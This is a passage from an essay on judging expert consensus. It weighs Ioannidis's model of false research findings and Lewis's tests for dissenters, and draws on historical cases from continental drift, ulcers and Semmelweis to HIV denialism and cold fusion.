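- u is bias, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway.

The share of positive findings that are true is then

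((1 − β)R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR).

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R is 0.1. Their studies have 80 percent power.

| | True hypotheses reported as positive | False hypotheses reported as positive | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| u = 0.3 | 86 | 335 | 20% |

In the second row, researchers also report as findings 30 percent of the 20 real effects their studies missed and 30 percent of the 950 false hypotheses for which their studies correctly found nothing. The result matches Ioannidis's estimate that even a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology may have only a one in five chance of being right. He estimates 85 percent for a good randomised trial of a treatment that had an even chance of working.

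Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the formula is simpler in terms of odds. Without bias, the likelihood ratio of a positive finding is the study's power divided by α, or 0.8/0.05 = 16. With bias u at 0.3, the ratio falls to about 2.6.

This is a better error theory than a general complaint about publish-or-perish, partly because it predicts where the errors will be. Findings should be less reliable where studies and effects are small, where researchers test many long shots, and where they have more freedom in analysing their data. The model also predicts that the errors will mostly be reports of effects that don't exist. Ioannidis allows for a reverse bias that hides real effects but thinks it is less common. His model is therefore little help to someone who believes that specialists have overlooked a real effect, as the aerosol scientist did in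 2020.

But the amount of bias is an assumption. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they find "a degree of circularity" in the proof. The model prevents any study from being more than modest evidence. With u at 0.3, even a perfect study would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.3, so in the example above no amount of data could raise the share of true findings beyond 25 percent. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the share probably stays below half even with no bias, except in randomised or very large studies. That answer still depends on an assumption about how many of the tested hypotheses are true.

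Repeating the studies tests the model without assuming its conclusion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most attempts were almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. The attempts succeeded for 49 percent of the papers and 55 percent of the claims, and earlier projects in these fields also succeeded about half the time. If real effects always replicated and false ones replicated by luck 2.5 percent of the time, a success rate of 49 percent would mean that about 48 percent of the findings were true. The real figure could be higher, because a real effect is easier to miss if it is smaller than first reported.

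So "most" may be slightly too strong for the social sciences, and "one in five" is much too pessimistic. The rate also depends on what counts as success, and ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen ways of judging it. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10, which suggests that many of the original findings were exaggerated rather than simply false. The model can't represent exaggeration, because it sorts every hypothesis into true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have also called the model's assumptions pessimistic.

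The pattern across fields fits the model better. The model predicts that searches for disease genes among thousands of candidates should do worst. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of such work. Of 166 reported links between a gene and a common disease that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Consistent replication is a stricter standard than replicating once, but the difference from the social sciences is very large.

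A success rate of about half can't show how much of the problem is bias. The formula gives 48 percent if one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, power is 46 percent and there is no bias. It gives the same figure if one is true for every three that are false, power is 50 percent and bias (u) is 0.17. Evidence of bias has to come from elsewhere, such as the replication team's check of every result in 200 papers from the larger pool it had drawn on. About 90 percent of those results were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80 percent power would produce significant results only 80 percent of the time, so something was probably filtering or improving the results. This supports the error theory whether or not any particular finding is false, so a dissenter can cite it without first proving a finding wrong.

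### "How are you better?"

Suppose someone uses Ioannidis's model to dismiss nutrition researchers and then recommends a diet of his own. The model has a clear mechanism and independent support, but it doesn't make the diet any more likely to work. Lewis thinks attempts to debunk experts often fail because they don't answer "How are you better?", and he describes four ways this can happen.

Debunking the experts may remove only one of their advantages. If nutrition researchers have a poor record, the dissenter is at best their equal on that point, unless his own record is better. The researchers still know more physiology and have read more trials.

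An error theory may apply just as well to the dissenter. Lewis's example is ideological bias in economics, which can affect amateurs as easily as professionals. The man with the diet probably chose it because of published positive findings too, and he may be at least as attached to it as any researcher is to a theory. He may also lack checks on such biases, like a colleague who insists on a larger trial.

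Even a bias that affects only the experts may leave them better placed overall. Lewis observes that in psychology, true results were probably over-represented in the journals even before researchers began to worry about replication. In the worked example above, only 20 percent of the positive findings were true under heavy bias, but only 9 percent of the hypotheses were true to begin with. Someone who trusted the journals would usually be wrong, but less often than someone who picked a hypothesis without any evidence.

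Finally, a dissenter who discredits one group of experts may still face another. If professional philosophers were too compromised to trust about consciousness, Lewis says, we might turn to intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it a lot. If they don't share the dissenter's confidence either, outsiders should still reject his view. Lewis is especially suspicious of a debunking so general that it leaves the dissenter with no peers.

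An error theory that explains away only some of the disagreement should change the dissenter's view only partly. Philosophers who believe in God are more likely to think that free will is incompatible with determinism. Someone who is sure that belief in God is irrational could leave these philosophers out of the count, which would favour the compatibilists. But the remaining philosophers are still far from unanimous, so Lewis thinks this person shouldn't be very confident of compatibilism.

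The aerosol scientist of 2020 does well on all four tests. The droplet rule had misled infection-control specialists, but not aerosol researchers, about physics central to the question. The specialists still knew more about patients and outbreaks, but they had been interpreting much of that evidence with the faulty rule. Many aerosol researchers, the other obvious group to consult, agreed with the dissenter. The neighbour would fail the first three tests if he relied on his own judgment, but once he had reason to doubt one group of experts, he could follow the other.

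### Where the tests are too strict

Lewis's third test is who is better placed overall, but a dissenter may have an advantage on only one question. Yudkowsky, who thinks people confuse such comparisons with rankings of status, tells two stories about doctors. When his girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke, but the emergency room staff seemed unconcerned, and it turned out to be a migraine. On another occasion a dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and gave him a steroid cream that didn't cure it. Eight years later he read about antifungal shampoo and ordered a stronger version from abroad, and the problem largely went away. A dermatologist knows far more about skin than he does, but by then he knew that the cream had failed and could test the shampoo himself.

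Experts' knowledge can also be narrower than their reputation. A commenter on Lewis's essay once owned a company that made music notation software and considered himself one of a handful of world experts on the subject, but he had never used, and had hardly seen, any such program except his own. A musician who had tried three of these programs would have done worse than him on Lewis's third test but would have been a better person to ask which one to buy.

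People can also mistake the tests for conditions on any disagreement. *Against Modesty's Bailey* accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, but objects when defenders of modesty move from that to the much stronger claim that nobody may disagree much with experts without citing specific information the experts lack. Lewis's tests are reasonable for someone who wants to replace the experts' judgment with his own. Someone who only wants to trust the experts less has less to prove. If a bias lowers the probability that a consensus supports from 0.95 to 0.7, a person can adopt the lower figure without being better than the experts at anything. The man with the diet may therefore be right to doubt the nutrition researchers, provided he also doubts his diet.

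Some questions have no experts to compare oneself with. Lewis estimated how many years of healthy life a doctor adds over a career, and says he may be the world's leading expert on this because nobody else has really looked into it. He suggests imagining that many people at least as reasonable as oneself had studied the question, and asking whether they would agree. He suspects that a specialist could have applied his statistical methods better, so he is less confident in his answer than his analysis would suggest. The advice is sensible, but a less self-critical person could easily pass the test by imagining experts who agree.

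The fourth test can be hard to finish, because there may always be another group to consult. Lewis notes that public health experts generally know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own. The people who know about nicotine may be scattered across several fields. Finding them can take a lot of work, and learning as much as they know can take even more. A smoker deciding this week whether to switch to nicotine gum can't reasonably wait until he has ruled out every group that might know better.

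## Did scientists whose dissent was vindicated know why their colleagues were wrong?

Few dissenters can pass tests like these during a dispute, and some who couldn't turned out to be right. Alfred Wegener, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, Ignaz Semmelweis and the aerosol scientists of 2020 all contradicted the specialists of their day and were right on the main point. For each, we can compare the evidence they had, their explanation of the specialists' error, and what historians think now.

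### Continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Their coastlines fit together, and many fossils and rock formations on distant continents match. European geologists had explained the fossils by supposing that land between the continents had sunk to become ocean floor. But measurements of gravity indicated that continents float on denser material, so they couldn't simply sink. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, presents Wegener's theory as a way to accept both the matching fossils and the gravity measurements, because continents that had once touched could have moved sideways instead of sinking.

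Wegener also mapped the traces of an ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago. They are scattered over almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts, but on his map of the joined continents they cluster around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this impressed even his critics.

Other parts of his case were weak. He suggested that the Earth's rotation or the pull of the tides might move the continents, and Discover's *Continental Drift* calls the criticism of these suggestions valid. He also thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, hundreds of times its actual speed. Some opponents attributed his views to his character. The British geologist Philip Lake said Wegener was "not seeking truth; he is advocating a cause".

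Wegener's own explanation of the disagreement was milder. In the foreword to the 1929 edition of his book, he complained that scientists still didn't understand that they could settle questions about the planet's past only by combining evidence from all the earth sciences. On this view, each of his opponents had looked mainly at their own field. Opinion in Germany does seem to have divided by field. The physicist Trefil writes that hard-rock geologists generally opposed the theory and theoretical geophysicists supported it. Wegener also admitted that nobody had yet explained the forces involved.

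According to Oreskes, many later accounts are wrong to say that geologists rejected continental drift because it lacked a mechanism. Scientists in several countries proposed mechanisms in the 1920s and debated them at length. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought continents might slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought heat from radioactivity periodically melted the layer beneath the continents. Arthur Holmes, in Britain, proposed that this heat drives slow currents in the mantle that carry the continents. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, and his account is close to the modern one, but opposition to drift continued in America.

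The lack of a mechanism also can't explain why Americans were more hostile to drift than Europeans, since neither group had one. Oreskes attributes the difference to three American commitments. American geologists thought a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to have started with one theory and looked for support. They had also predicted gravity measurements across the United States very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense. Drift implied that compression would thicken the crust, which contradicted this assumption. Finally, they interpreted the past by the present, for example by using fossil animals to identify ancient climate zones, and drift made such inferences unreliable.

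Other explanations fit the same contrast. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so they had little need of a theory that solved its puzzles. This would also help explain why one of Wegener's strongest supporters, Alexander du Toit, was South African. Newman's *American Intransigence* disputes the view, often held by historians, that a 1926 symposium in New York turned Americans against drift. It argues that Americans had already discussed the theory extensively, and that the papers against it were too weak to justify rejecting it. Pellegrini (2019) quotes Newman blaming "American chauvinism and recalcitrance", and quotes others who say that scientists of the time couldn't test the theory rigorously and had no convincing mechanism for it.

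The last of these views is compatible with much of what Oreskes says. Geologists had several possible mechanisms, but little direct evidence for any of them. Someone who says geologists lacked a mechanism may only mean that they lacked a well-supported one. This still doesn't explain the difference between America and Europe.

Geologists settled whether continents move without resolving any of this. In the 1960s, researchers reasoned that if new sea floor spreads outward from mid-ocean ridges while the Earth's magnetic field repeatedly reverses, the rock should form parallel stripes of alternating magnetisation. By 1966, surveys had found the stripes. Most geologists soon accepted that continents move, more than thirty years after Wegener's death.

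### Ulcers

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and they tested 100 patients for the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. All 13 patients with an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, had it. Thagard reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) that by 1983 Marshall was convinced the bacterium was the main cause of peptic ulcers, the sores that form in the stomach or duodenum. Most specialists blamed excess acid.

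The link between the bacterium and ulcers was very unlikely to be chance. *Barry J. Marshall*, Marshall's biographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, puts the share of people in Perth with the bacterium at 30 to 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the probability that 13 unrelated patients would all have it is 1 in 8,192. But the result couldn't show whether the bacteria caused the ulcers or settled in stomachs that were already diseased.

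The specialists had good evidence too. Acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy*. Doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer. The acid theory's main weakness was that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment.

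Marshall recalls that people disputed his results "not on the basis of science but because they simply could not be true". He thinks it helped that he had not yet learned the dogma of a specialty. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". In the 2008 interview *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, Swan suggested that drug companies had resisted the theory to protect their sales. Marshall agreed, saying the ulcer-drug business had been worth three to five billion dollars. He also blamed the conservatism of American doctors. These recollections all date from after the dispute, so they are imperfect evidence of what he thought in 1984.

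Drug companies had commercial reasons both to oppose and to support Marshall's work, so the story that they resisted it is at best half right. Firms that sold acid-reducing drugs for long-term use stood to lose from a cure, and Marshall says they funded research meant to prove him wrong. But Procter & Gamble sold a drug containing bismuth, which acts against the bacterium, and it paid for Marshall's fellowship in the United States. *Transitioning of Helicobacter pylori Therapy from Trial and Error to Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes how AstraZeneca sponsored conferences on the bacterium to promote omeprazole, a newer acid-reducing drug that looked useful as part of the treatment.

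The timing doesn't fit the story well either. In 1985 and 1986, Marshall, Warren and others ran a trial with 100 ulcer patients. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 percent of the patients who still had the bacterium and 21 percent of those who no longer had it. Critics, including Peterson, objected that bismuth might be healing the ulcers in some other way. Bismuth also darkens stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. Austrian researchers answered both objections in 1993 with a trial that used antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85 percent of the patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2 percent of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

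The panel met ten years after Marshall and Warren published their study of the 100 patients, but only about a year after the Austrian trial. Much of the delay was spent on experiments the critics were right to ask for, though ordinary doctors were slower to change their treatments. Marshall did meet some obstruction. A conference rejected his 1983 report although it accepted 59 of 67 submissions, and he says senior American gastroenterologists later had a policy of turning such papers away. Yet he also says that Peterson and two other prominent American critics, David Graham and Martin Blaser, set out to disprove his theory and quickly became leading researchers on the bacterium. At one point Marshall thought, wrongly, that acceptance would have to wait for a new generation of gastroenterologists. That forecast would have made sense if his critics had held their views because of dogma or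 money.

Warren and Marshall also had a theory about why the field had earlier dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century, and some had suspected that they caused ulcers. The usual explanation, which comes mainly from the two of them, is that Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, misled the field in 1954. Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, because his method was unsuitable for detecting them.

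Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this explanation. If Palmer had turned researchers away from the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, they should have been taking it seriously just before he published. They searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. The letters "acid" appeared in 145 of them, but only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in a list. The search may have missed papers in other languages or outside the one database it covered, but Palmer can hardly have turned the field away from an idea that so few people were discussing.

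Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. One early researcher, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgically removing them. Meanwhile, surgeons were having success with an operation that reduced acid by cutting a nerve, and many doctors had come to believe that stress caused ulcers. Although Marshall and Warren were right about the disease, they were apparently wrong about this part of its history.

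### Childbed fever

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first and midwives in the second. The clinics took new patients on alternate days for most of the week. Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in the first clinic, published the clinics' death figures in his 1861 book on childbed fever, an infection that often killed women after they gave birth.

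| Period | First clinic: deaths / births | Second clinic: deaths / births |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 1,989 / 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 / 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 / 3,219 (1.3%) |

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. His body showed changes like those in women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who did autopsies while midwives did not, were carrying something from corpses to patients on their hands. In May he had everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Forty-five women died there in 1848, compared with the roughly 350 who would have died at the earlier rate.

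This was excellent evidence for washing hands, but weaker evidence for what Semmelweis came to believe about the cause. He first blamed particles from corpses, then any decaying animal matter, and eventually held that such matter caused every case. Doctors knew of outbreaks in places where nobody did autopsies. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, also doubted that enough material could stay under a doctor's fingernails to kill a patient. Semmelweis could not show what the material was, and researchers identified the bacteria only after his death in 1865.

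Semmelweis's theory explained one of his opponents' mistakes. They attributed the fever to something in the air or weather, partly because deaths varied with the season. Semmelweis answered that the deaths varied because students did more autopsies in winter. But when prominent professors remained unconvinced, he began accusing them. In an open letter, he told the obstetrician Friedrich Scanzoni that he would be a murderer if he went on teaching the old doctrine without refuting the new one. This accusation concerns Scanzoni's conduct and doesn't explain why he believed the old doctrine.

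The surgeon and historian Sherwin Nuland, in *The Doctors' Plague* (2003), largely blames Semmelweis himself for his failure to persuade his colleagues. Semmelweis was slow to publish, neglected experiments that might have persuaded people, and left Vienna abruptly in 1850. The popular legend instead blames arrogant doctors who refused to wash their hands and drove him mad. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki goes further than Nuland in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), arguing that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, which makes his colleagues' rejection of his views much less puzzling. Others point to hospital politics, since his superior, Johann Klein, was at odds with the younger doctors who supported him.

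These accounts concern somewhat different errors. Poor arguments for a complete theory of the disease could excuse doctors for rejecting it, but they are a weaker excuse for not trying a cheap precaution after such a large fall in deaths.

### Airborne COVID-19

In an April 2020 paper, the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Junji Cao wrote that it was difficult to explain why public health authorities gave so little weight to the airborne spread of COVID-19. They suggested that one reason might be that viruses are hard to detect directly in the air.

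In July, Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. They cited the physics of small particles and evidence from outbreaks, such as one at a restaurant in Guangzhou where the virus infected people from three separate parties, although video showed no contact between the parties. They conceded that not everyone accepted airborne transmission, but argued that the evidence was already strong enough to justify precautions such as better ventilation. They did not explain how the experts had come to be mistaken.

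The scientists did know one thing that was wrong with the official view. Linsey Marr, an aerosol researcher at Virginia Tech, had noticed years earlier that the 5-micrometre boundary between droplets and aerosols made no physical sense, but she didn't know where the number had come from. In 2021 Randall, Ewing and colleagues, including Marr, traced it to a probable confusion of two limits. In the 1930s the engineer William Wells had found that droplets smaller than about 100 micrometres dry out before they reach the floor, and what remains can float. Tuberculosis researchers had found that particles must be smaller than about 5 micrometres to reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where that disease takes hold. Later writers apparently took 5 micrometres as the limit for floating.

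In 2022, after the World Health Organization had changed its position, Jimenez and colleagues published their longer history, which describes Charles Chapin's campaign against the idea of airborne disease. In July 2020 the WHO had said only that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that it should have accepted airborne spread much earlier. In 2024 the WHO adopted new terms that dropped the size boundary and referred to "infectious respiratory particles" of any size.

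Although this history is well documented, the specialists' error may have had other causes. A confused number in textbooks can explain why they started with the droplet theory, but it is less clear why some of them kept it after physicists pointed out the confusion. At that stage, the cost of masks and ventilation, or reluctance to reverse public advice, may have mattered more.

### Evidence first, explanation later

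| Dissenter | Claim | Evidence at the time | Dissenter's explanation of the error | Explanations offered now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Continents move | Matching coastlines, fossils, rocks and traces of ice | Specialists ignored other fields' evidence | American views of method, regional interests, no well-supported mechanism |
| Marshall and Warren | Bacteria cause most ulcers | Bacteria in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers | Dogma, drug-company money, Palmer's study | Success of acid treatments, failures of earlier bacterial research |
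| Semmelweis | Decaying matter on hands causes childbed fever | Deaths fell from 9.9 to 1.3 percent | Misread seasonal patterns, ignorance, bad faith | His own poor arguments and late publication, hospital politics |
| Aerosol scientists | COVID-19 spreads through the air | Physics of small particles, outbreaks without contact | Airborne viruses are hard to detect, the size rule is wrong | Confusion of two size limits, reaction against old theories of bad air, cost |

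In each case the dissenters had substantial evidence before anyone had a well-supported explanation of the experts' error. The best explanations came later, sometimes by decades, from people who could work through archives and old journals. More evidence about continents and ulcers changed the experts' minds. To offer a good explanation of the error, Wegener and Marshall would have had to wait until the dispute was over.

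These scientists were sometimes more confident than their evidence justified, though. Results from thirteen patients were enough to make a bacterial cause worth testing, and much more probable than most gastroenterologists thought. They didn't justify Marshall's certainty, but he could have asked for a trial without being certain. Wegener had strong reasons to think the continents had moved, but poor reasons for his account of what moved them.

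Being right about the science also gave these dissenters no special insight into their colleagues. Marshall's case is the clearest because Radomski and colleagues could check part of his account against the journals. He had studied the bacteria closely, but finding out why gastroenterologists of the 1940s ignored them required a different kind of research. Getting that history wrong doesn't weaken the evidence from the later trials.

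According to several of the modern explanations, the experts had respectable reasons for their false beliefs. The acid theory came with treatments that worked, American geologists' assumptions about the crust gave accurate predictions, and Semmelweis's arguments had gaps. Laudan thought historians should look for such reasons first. Historians who think the dissenter's evidence was already overwhelming have more error to explain, so they tend to look for dogma, politics or national pride. Historians therefore disagree about causes partly because they disagree about how strong the evidence was in 1926 or 1984.

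Historians know that Wegener was right and have had more than half a century to study his opponents, but they still haven't agreed on why those opponents were wrong. A dissenter in a current dispute has less information about the experts' motives, is a party to the quarrel, and doesn't yet know who will win. That is a reason for the dissenter not to rely heavily on one specific explanation of the experts' error.

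### A sample of winners

All four cases are here because the dissenters won. Even one such case could show that someone can be right without a good error theory. But to learn how often such people are right, or whether dissenters with an error theory do better than those without one, we would need comparable information about dissenters who lost. A complaint about dogma, like the excuses on Hanson's list, is a sign of being right only if failed dissenters make it less often.

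Famous vindications may also be rarer than they seem. Radomski and colleagues say it is quite unusual for a whole field to abandon or ignore the better hypothesis, and give Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers as the most prominent examples. They think the field more often splits and the dispute continues. Many defences of unpopular ideas cite the same few names, which makes these cases familiar.

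The sample is also biased towards long and bitter disputes. Dissenters who persuade their field quickly seldom appear in lists of persecuted geniuses, so these lists exaggerate how much resistance correct ideas usually meet. Vindicated dissenters also tell much of the story themselves. Marshall, for example, edited *Helicobacter Pioneers*, a collection of accounts by and about people who had studied stomach bacteria before or alongside him. When dissenters who were wrong write about the experts' stubbornness, their accounts rarely get the same attention.

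Even after a dissenter is vindicated, people can still argue over why the experts are supposedly wrong. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* denies that the bacterium causes ulcers and attributes the present consensus to experts mistaking an association for a cause. That was a fair criticism of the evidence from the 13 patients in Perth, but it is much harder to maintain after trials in which patients who got rid of the bacterium mostly stopped having ulcers.

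*Helicobacter Pioneers* also includes John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece who began treating ulcers as an infection in 1958. He developed a pill that combined antibiotics with vitamin A, and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. An American medical journal rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve the pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began their work together.

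Lykoudis was probably right that ulcers are an infection, and his pill may well have worked. But Science-Based Medicine points out how closely he resembled promoters of worthless cures, who also have grateful patients, political allies and hostile regulators. He never identified the bacterium. When officials asked which one he meant, he suggested various known ones without making a strong case for any. An official who heard him complain about the medical establishment in 1967 would have learned almost nothing about whether the pill worked. But he also proposed a trial in which a state hospital would give 50 patients his pill and 50 the usual treatment. If the pill was even half as good as he claimed, the trial would probably have shown it, whatever anyone thought of his opponents' motives.

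## How did dissenters who were wrong explain the experts' error?

Lewis observes that most crackpots have a story of persecution to explain why the mainstream doesn't recognise them, and that some of the harshest critics of the medical establishment promote complementary medicine. Marshall also complained of dogma and drug-company money, but he was right about ulcers. Two well-documented cases of dissenters who were wrong are the denial that HIV causes AIDS and the claim to have achieved tabletop nuclear fusion.

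### HIV

Peter Duesberg, a professor of molecular and cell biology at Berkeley, had discovered the first cancer-related gene in 1970 and was a leading authority on retroviruses, the group to which HIV belongs. In the late 1980s he began arguing that HIV is harmless. He thought that long-term drug use and AZT, the first drug licensed against HIV, caused AIDS in America and Europe. In Africa, he said, doctors were giving a new name to old diseases such as tuberculosis.

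Some of Duesberg's objections were reasonable at the time. People infected with HIV typically stayed well for about ten years, the virus was hard to isolate from patients, and nobody knew how it destroyed the immune system. Duesberg argued that it could not do so by killing cells directly. By 1995 other scientists had conceded this point, according to a 1996 essay in The New York Review of Books.

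Duesberg had several explanations for the experts' supposed mistake. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that the US Centers for Disease Control needed an epidemic to justify its existence, and that virologists who had failed to find a viral cause of cancer needed a new disease. Peer review then discouraged doubt, in his account, because scientists depend on colleagues for grants, promotions and prizes. He also pointed out that doctors had once blamed germs for scurvy and pellagra, which are vitamin deficiencies.

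The most specific explanation comes from Reason's *What Causes AIDS?*, a 1994 article by HIV dissenters. American officials defined AIDS as any of about 30 diseases in someone who tested positive for HIV, so a patient with tuberculosis had AIDS only if the test was positive. The dissenters argued that the correlation between HIV and AIDS was therefore mostly a product of the definition. This explanation can be tested, because a definition can't affect how many people die. The dissenters expected properly controlled studies of haemophiliacs, many of whom had caught HIV from blood products, to find the same illnesses with or without the virus.

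In 1995 the British researcher Sarah Darby reported that, before 1985, about 8 in every 1,000 UK patients with severe haemophilia died each year. The rate then stayed the same for those without HIV but rose to 81 in 1,000 by 1991–92 for those with it. The *Reason* article had suggested that impurities in blood products might be making haemophiliacs ill, but impurities should have harmed the uninfected patients too. Duesberg could still blame AZT, but he expected drugs that attack HIV to make patients worse. In January 1996 researchers reported that a newer one, ritonavir, had cut deaths by more than 40 percent among over a thousand very ill patients.

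Duesberg was right that the establishment had turned against him. The National Institutes of Health declined to renew his main cancer grant. Funders rejected three proposals to test whether nitrite inhalants, a recreational drug, cause AIDS, although the editor of *Science* had written in support of two. The essay in The New York Review of Books rejects his theory but argues that somebody should have paid for the test. Still, the rejections are weak evidence of dogma, because reviewers might have correctly judged that the idea was wrong.

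He was also partly right about commercial influence. When a large trial found that giving AZT early did not help patients, the drug's manufacturer tried to discredit the trial, which it had helped to design. But the researchers published the result, which they would probably not have done if commercial interests controlled the field as completely as the dissenters supposed.

### The cost in South Africa

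Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, read the dissenters' work and decided in 1999 that the consensus sounded too much like a "biblical absolute truth", according to Times Higher Education's *Unconventional thinkers or recklessly dangerous minds?* The next year he appointed a panel of advisers, nearly half of whom, including Duesberg, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki seems to have taken the experts' certainty as a sign of dogma, but overwhelming evidence would have made them just as certain. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies, although the manufacturer had offered it free. It also obstructed international grants for treatment.

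In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many people died as a result. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients the country could have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died of AIDS, and the country treated 23 percent of those in need when it could have treated 50 percent, so they attributed about 86,400 deaths to the policy. The total for 2000 to 2005 was about 334,000 deaths. On average, treatment would have given each of these people almost seven more years of life. The policy also led to about 35,000 babies being born with HIV.

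The total depends mainly on how many people South Africa could have treated. It falls to about 227,000 if coverage could have reached only 40 percent by 2005, and rises to about 503,000 if coverage could have reached 70 percent, roughly what neighbouring Namibia achieved. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports a separate estimate by Nattrass. She found that South Africa could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had provided the drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy.

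Both estimates measure the effect of the policy, but not how much of that effect was due to Duesberg. They illustrate why Sumner would carry out the consensus policy if he were dictator, whatever he believed. Duesberg's articles did far less harm while they were only one side of an argument among scientists.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current between palladium and platinum electrodes in a solution containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They claimed that deuterium atoms packed closely enough inside one electrode to fuse and release heat.

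At first, laboratories at Texas A&M and Georgia Tech reported signs of fusion too, Nicholas Wade recalls in the London Review of Books. Utah's legislature voted 96 to 3 to spend $5 million on research, and the university's president asked Congress for $25 million. But by December, Physics Today was reporting that attempts to repeat the experiment had failed at Los Alamos, MIT, Yale, Caltech and hundreds of other places. A few laboratories still saw some evidence of the effect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cold Fusion Teaches a Basic Research Lesson*, but a US Department of Energy panel advised against funding it.

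Believers in cold fusion said that physicists were protecting their budgets. The government had spent billions of dollars on hot fusion, which requires temperatures of millions of degrees, and a cheap alternative would have threatened that funding. *Cold Fusion Cover-Up*, on the anonymous website conspiracytheory-net, puts the spending by 1989 at over $20 billion. Advocates also note that after MIT published an influential negative report, a president of the university served on a panel that recommended more money for hot fusion (Cold Fusion Now, *MIT and Cold Fusion Report*).

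*The life and brutal death of a cold fusion crusader* (Eaves, 2016) describes Eugene Mallove as one of the most outspoken advocates of cold fusion. He accused MIT's researchers of manipulating their data, and MIT replied that it had only made a standard correction. Plotkin's *The War Against Cold Fusion* reports that after an investigation, the researchers added an appendix to their report saying they had been looking for a sudden release of heat, an aim the original report had not mentioned. Mallove objected that scientists don't usually get to redefine an experiment to match its results.

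His objection may have been fair, but it concerned only one laboratory. Even if every figure from MIT were worthless, hundreds of other failures to confirm the discovery would remain. The broader charge about budgets is a poor explanation for those failures, since most of the laboratories involved presumably had no hot-fusion programme to protect, and success could have made a scientist famous. The believers also had money at stake, as the request to Congress shows.

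Interest in cold fusion has revived under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". In March 2023 the Department of Energy's research agency, ARPA-E, announced grants to eight teams studying it. A member of one team writes in The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* that this was the department's first such funding in 30 years. The grants suggest the subject deserves another look, but they don't show that Pons and Fleischmann produced fusion.

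### The amyloid dispute

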